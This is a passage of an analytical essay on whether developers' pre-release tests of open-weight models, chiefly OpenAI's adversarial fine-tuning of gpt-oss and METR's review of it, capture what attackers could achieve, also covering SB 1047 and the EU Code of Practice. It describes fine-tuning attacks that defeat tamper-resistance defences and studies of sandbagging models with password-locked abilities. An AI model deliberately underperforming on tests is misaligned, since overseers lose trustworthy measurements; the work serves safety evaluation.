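Earlier claims about resistance have not held up well. Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to withstand the kind of rigorous attack testing the paper considered. The defended model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues later repeated three of the paper's fine-tuning attacks. In the original tests, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%.

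Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original code and settings, changing only the randomness in training. The best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. RepNoise also failed in some of their repeated runs. An attacker could therefore defeat either defence just by repeating the attack.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found the same instability in RepNoise. In one setting, the model's harmfulness score after an attack was 16, 44 or 37, depending on the random starting point. A test using only the first run would have ranked RepNoise above a rival defence that beat it in the other two. Developers should therefore repeat each fine-tuning run in a release test and report the worst result.

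A measure of resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't cover attacks that use other methods. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simpler, well-known attacks on protected models and raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### The dispute in law

California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing. It required developers to take reasonable care, before releasing such a model, to prevent it and any versions fine-tuned by others from causing or enabling critical harm. If someone spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used enough computing, the result counted as a new model and the duty passed to them.

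Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in *Fortune* that developers can't predict every possible use of their models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, maintained that it would require only the largest developers to do safety testing they had already promised. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law based on cost and size could leave out smaller models that were just as dangerous.

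Li's objection is true, but "reasonable care" is a lower standard than foreseeing everything, and courts apply it to other products whose uses nobody can fully predict. The $10 million limit also narrowed the endless range of fine-tunes to one that a large company could plausibly sample. OpenAI's seven-figure budget would have covered most of that range on the day of release, but less of it each year as fine-tuning costs fell. If costs halved every nine months, then after three years $10 million would buy a fine-tune that had originally cost $160 million.

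## The objection that a laboratory's test understates what attackers can achieve

Even a developer that picks the right kinds of fine-tuning may carry them out badly or stop too soon. Premise 3 assumes that the developer's effort and skill at least match those of attackers. The objection is that testers find only what they manage to bring out of a model, so their result is only a minimum for what attackers can achieve.

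According to Infosecurity Magazine, Eric Wallace, one of the paper's two lead authors, said the goal of OpenAI's test was a rough "upper bound" on the harm that adversaries could do. But OpenAI wrote in the model card that its cybersecurity scores "likely represent lower bounds", because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. A test of this kind can establish only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve.

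Attackers also have more time than the developer, who works towards a release date. People who download the weights have no deadline and can use methods invented later.

A developer that wants to release a model's weights also has a reason to stop testing early, because extra effort can only raise the highest danger found, which makes the release harder to defend. There is no public evidence that OpenAI held back in its tests, and it invited outsiders to suggest stronger methods.

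### The shortfalls that OpenAI's researchers conceded

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability because their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The cybersecurity set, for example, had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Finding such flaws is probably among the skills a serious attacker would most want.

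They also gave the model only simple tools, such as a browser or a terminal. Other researchers have had better results with systems that track progress and divide a task among several copies of a model. This could matter a lot for gpt-oss, because most of its failures at hacking were lapses in general competence. A supervising system might catch some of these lapses, and an attacker could build one without training the model.

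Finally, they didn't retrain the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. They think many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning, so this retraining could add something that reinforcement learning doesn't.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. OpenAI had given the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run that fine-tuned o4-mini instead of gpt-oss. METR reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing the weights.

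METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had limited the reviewers to proposals it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That was enough time to fix a test or add a dataset, but the limit probably ruled out spending several months collecting expert data, even though Wallace and colleagues name limited data as a weakness.

Within those limits, the review improved the test. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' abilities, and retested all the models. It also added the training data on faulty protocols, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability.

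METR's table lists eight recommendations as implemented, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional evaluations. METR says OpenAI counted nine. The difference may be an urgent recommendation about thresholds, which METR considered only partly addressed. According to the model card, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 urgent ones.

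The model card's second appendix explains why OpenAI declined the other three urgent recommendations. They probably didn't come from METR, which reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its own.

- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N, in which a system makes several attempts and picks the best, in every evaluation. OpenAI had already tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
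- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA gave it a safety signal that no other test did.
- The remaining proposal was to measure how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said that closed models already answered nearly all the harmless proxy questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

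Only the first of these is about getting more out of the model. OpenAI's reason for declining it is plausible, given the small gains it had seen in cybersecurity, but it was still a prediction about tests the company hadn't run.

### The unpublished thresholds

METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

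The missing thresholds matter because any test may understate a model's capability. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 30 on a test, and a better attacker could have raised that to 35. The five-point difference doesn't matter if the danger level is 50, but if it is 33, the developer has released a dangerous model by mistake. Outsiders can't tell which case applies unless they know the danger level.

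OpenAI has published only part of its criteria for rating a model High. The model card gives the expert score on TroubleshootingBench as an "indicative threshold", but OpenAI hasn't explained how many such thresholds a model must reach to count as High, or how it weighs them. This omission also affects the dispute about ProtocolQA. If a model must do well on ProtocolQA to count as High, keeping the test in the criteria makes a High rating less likely, because it was the only one of the four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

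METR would ideally like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. It recognises that new tests make this difficult, and suggests developers could instead update the thresholds regularly, as long as they share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post. METR states that it didn't change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed, from a passage about the thresholds, a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. As a result, the public can't see how OpenAI's account changed on the point where METR was least satisfied, though the edit doesn't show that OpenAI had anything to hide.

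### OpenAI's further checks

OpenAI can reply that its in-house tools and data, including the browsing data behind its Deep Research product, made it a far better attacker than most real attackers would be. It also tried several ways to raise the scores further, but gained little.

In cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger internal model, a precursor of o3. In a separate experiment, they had gpt-oss propose several actions at each step and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought the model up to o3's level. This is decent evidence that these methods offered no easy gains, but weaker evidence about the more elaborate systems that the researchers didn't build.

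They also estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again. They fitted a curve to the model's scores on professional challenges, using this formula for the share it would solve within k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how similar repeated attempts are. If p were 10% and the attempts were independent (α = 1), 12 attempts would solve 72% of the challenges. If α were 0.5, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes, the same 12 attempts would solve only 31%. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

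Needing 367 attempts is a serious obstacle for someone attacking a live system, where hundreds of failures would probably attract attention. But Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. At a dollar each, the attempts would cost $367 per target. The estimate of 367 is also uncertain. The model card describes 16 attempts per challenge, and if the estimate is based on those, the researchers extrapolated to more than twenty times as many attempts as they had made.

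In biology, Wallace and colleagues tried majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts. It didn't improve the score on the tacit knowledge test. But voting helps only if the right answer is already the most common one, whereas a good judge choosing among the answers might pick out a right answer that the model gives only occasionally. Wallace and colleagues list such a judge among the methods that could have raised performance.

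### Putting the filtered data back

OpenAI's reply about missing knowledge relies on its comparison with o4-mini. That comparison suggested that halving several of gpt-oss's biology datasets had made little difference, and that an attacker might not gain anything quickly by restoring the missing data.

The comparison is indirect because the two models differed in other ways. It also concerns the halving of general biology data, not the removal of hazardous documents. A model trained on half of a large collection may still learn most of its content, since the same facts often appear many times, but a document with rare information on a pathogen may have no substitute. The researchers themselves list putting the filtered documents back as a possible source of further gains.

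This reply is also in some tension with the case for filtering. If removing hazardous documents makes a model much less capable, putting them back should restore some of the capability. If it restores none, the filter probably had little effect. Thinking Machines mentions that this could happen because a capable model might work out the missing knowledge through general reasoning. A developer can consistently rely on both claims only if the knowledge is expensive to restore. The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues gave some support to this, but only against attacks costing roughly $100.

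### Where richer attackers fit in

All these replies are strongest when the attacker has little money or skill. They therefore suit biology, where OpenAI defines High capability in terms of helping novices, much better than cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. A state's hacking agency could have better data on real attacks than OpenAI does, and staff who know how to use it. A test with a seven-figure computing budget and no real zero-days in its training set provides little evidence of what such an agency could do.

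The best answer to this objection is that the richest attackers have less need of gpt-oss. Its main training run took 2.1 million chip-hours, which at $3 an hour would cost about $6.3 million. That figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, but it suggests that a state which could comfortably outspend OpenAI's test might be able to train a similar model itself, in which case access to gpt-oss would add little.

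That leaves a middle group of organisations that could fine-tune gpt-oss better than OpenAI did but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Some of them may have no harmful purpose. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the new weights. A malicious user could then build on that work without having the start-up's money or expertise. METR notes that this case lay outside OpenAI's threat model, so the reviewers were not asked to consider it. The gap matters because a biology start-up would have ordinary reasons to make a model better at biology.

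### Whether outsiders have done better

Outsiders could test premise 3 most directly by fine-tuning gpt-oss and comparing their scores with OpenAI's. No known public work reports a version that scored higher than OpenAI's on the same evaluations.

This is only slightly reassuring. OpenAI hasn't released its fine-tuned models or some of its evaluations, including the tacit knowledge test, so an outside team could exceed OpenAI's result without being able to show it. Anyone who did so for harmful purposes would have no reason to publish. OpenAI could make the check fairer by letting independent teams compete against its own researchers on the private tests, with comparable budgets and more than a few weeks to work.

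### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers can measure how much elicitation misses by hiding an ability in a model themselves, because they then know what there is to find. Greenblatt (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to perform a task well only when the prompt contained a password, then tested whether the ability could be recovered without the password.

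A few good demonstrations of a task were often enough for testers to recover a model's hidden ability in full. Training on one hidden ability could also bring back others, even ones locked with different passwords. When testers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, which supports OpenAI's choice of that method. But Greenblatt warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating. This exception becomes more important as models overtake experts, as gpt-oss already had on long-form questions about biological threats.

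Later results are less favourable to fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several ways to recover abilities from four versions of a Mistral model. ("Sandbagging" means deliberately doing badly on a test.) Two versions had password locks, and two were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted the internal signals behind their answers. The accuracies after elicitation, in percent, were as follows:

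| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The paper's method, which alters selected parts of the network | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

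Putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than either kind of fine-tuning on the locked models, but on the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did about twice as well as the five examples. A developer that relied on only one method could therefore badly underestimate what attackers can achieve with some models. The fine-tuning results varied widely between runs, by 17 points either way for one of the locked models, so these averages understate what an attacker could achieve by repeating the runs.

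*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes another alternative. The method records a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, then uses the difference to push it towards honest answers. About 40 pairs of recordings are enough to measure this difference. For the locked models, however, the honest recordings are made using the password. A tester who only suspects that a model has a hidden ability has no password, and may not have any honest answers to record.

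These experiments have limited bearing on gpt-oss because they measure the recovery of abilities a model already has, while OpenAI was also trying to add new ones. There is also no particular reason to think that gpt-oss had hidden abilities. But the experiments do show that a competent team can apply a standard method and miss more than half of what another method would find, without being able to tell from its own results.

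### What the EU expects of testers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns the worry about weak elicitation into a written standard for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation techniques, such as fine-tuning, that minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. They must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to each risk scenario, a requirement very close to premise 3.

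Under the Code, evaluation teams should also get enough computing, engineering support and time, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days isn't directly comparable, since it applied only to carrying out the reviewers' suggestions. The Code also calls for teams to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find any or the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe.

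The duty to match misuse actors gives the developer considerable discretion, because the developer draws up the scenarios. A company that considers only novices can meet the standard with much less effort than one that considers a state. The Code gives figures for one type of outside attacker, equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but that definition describes people breaking into an organisation. The Code has no such figures for people who fine-tune a published model.

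The Code also has a narrow reach. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and say they assumed these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That presumption probably doesn't cover gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model whose developer has published the most thorough test of this kind. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, each of which can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, so the total is at most roughly 7.5 × 10^24 operations.
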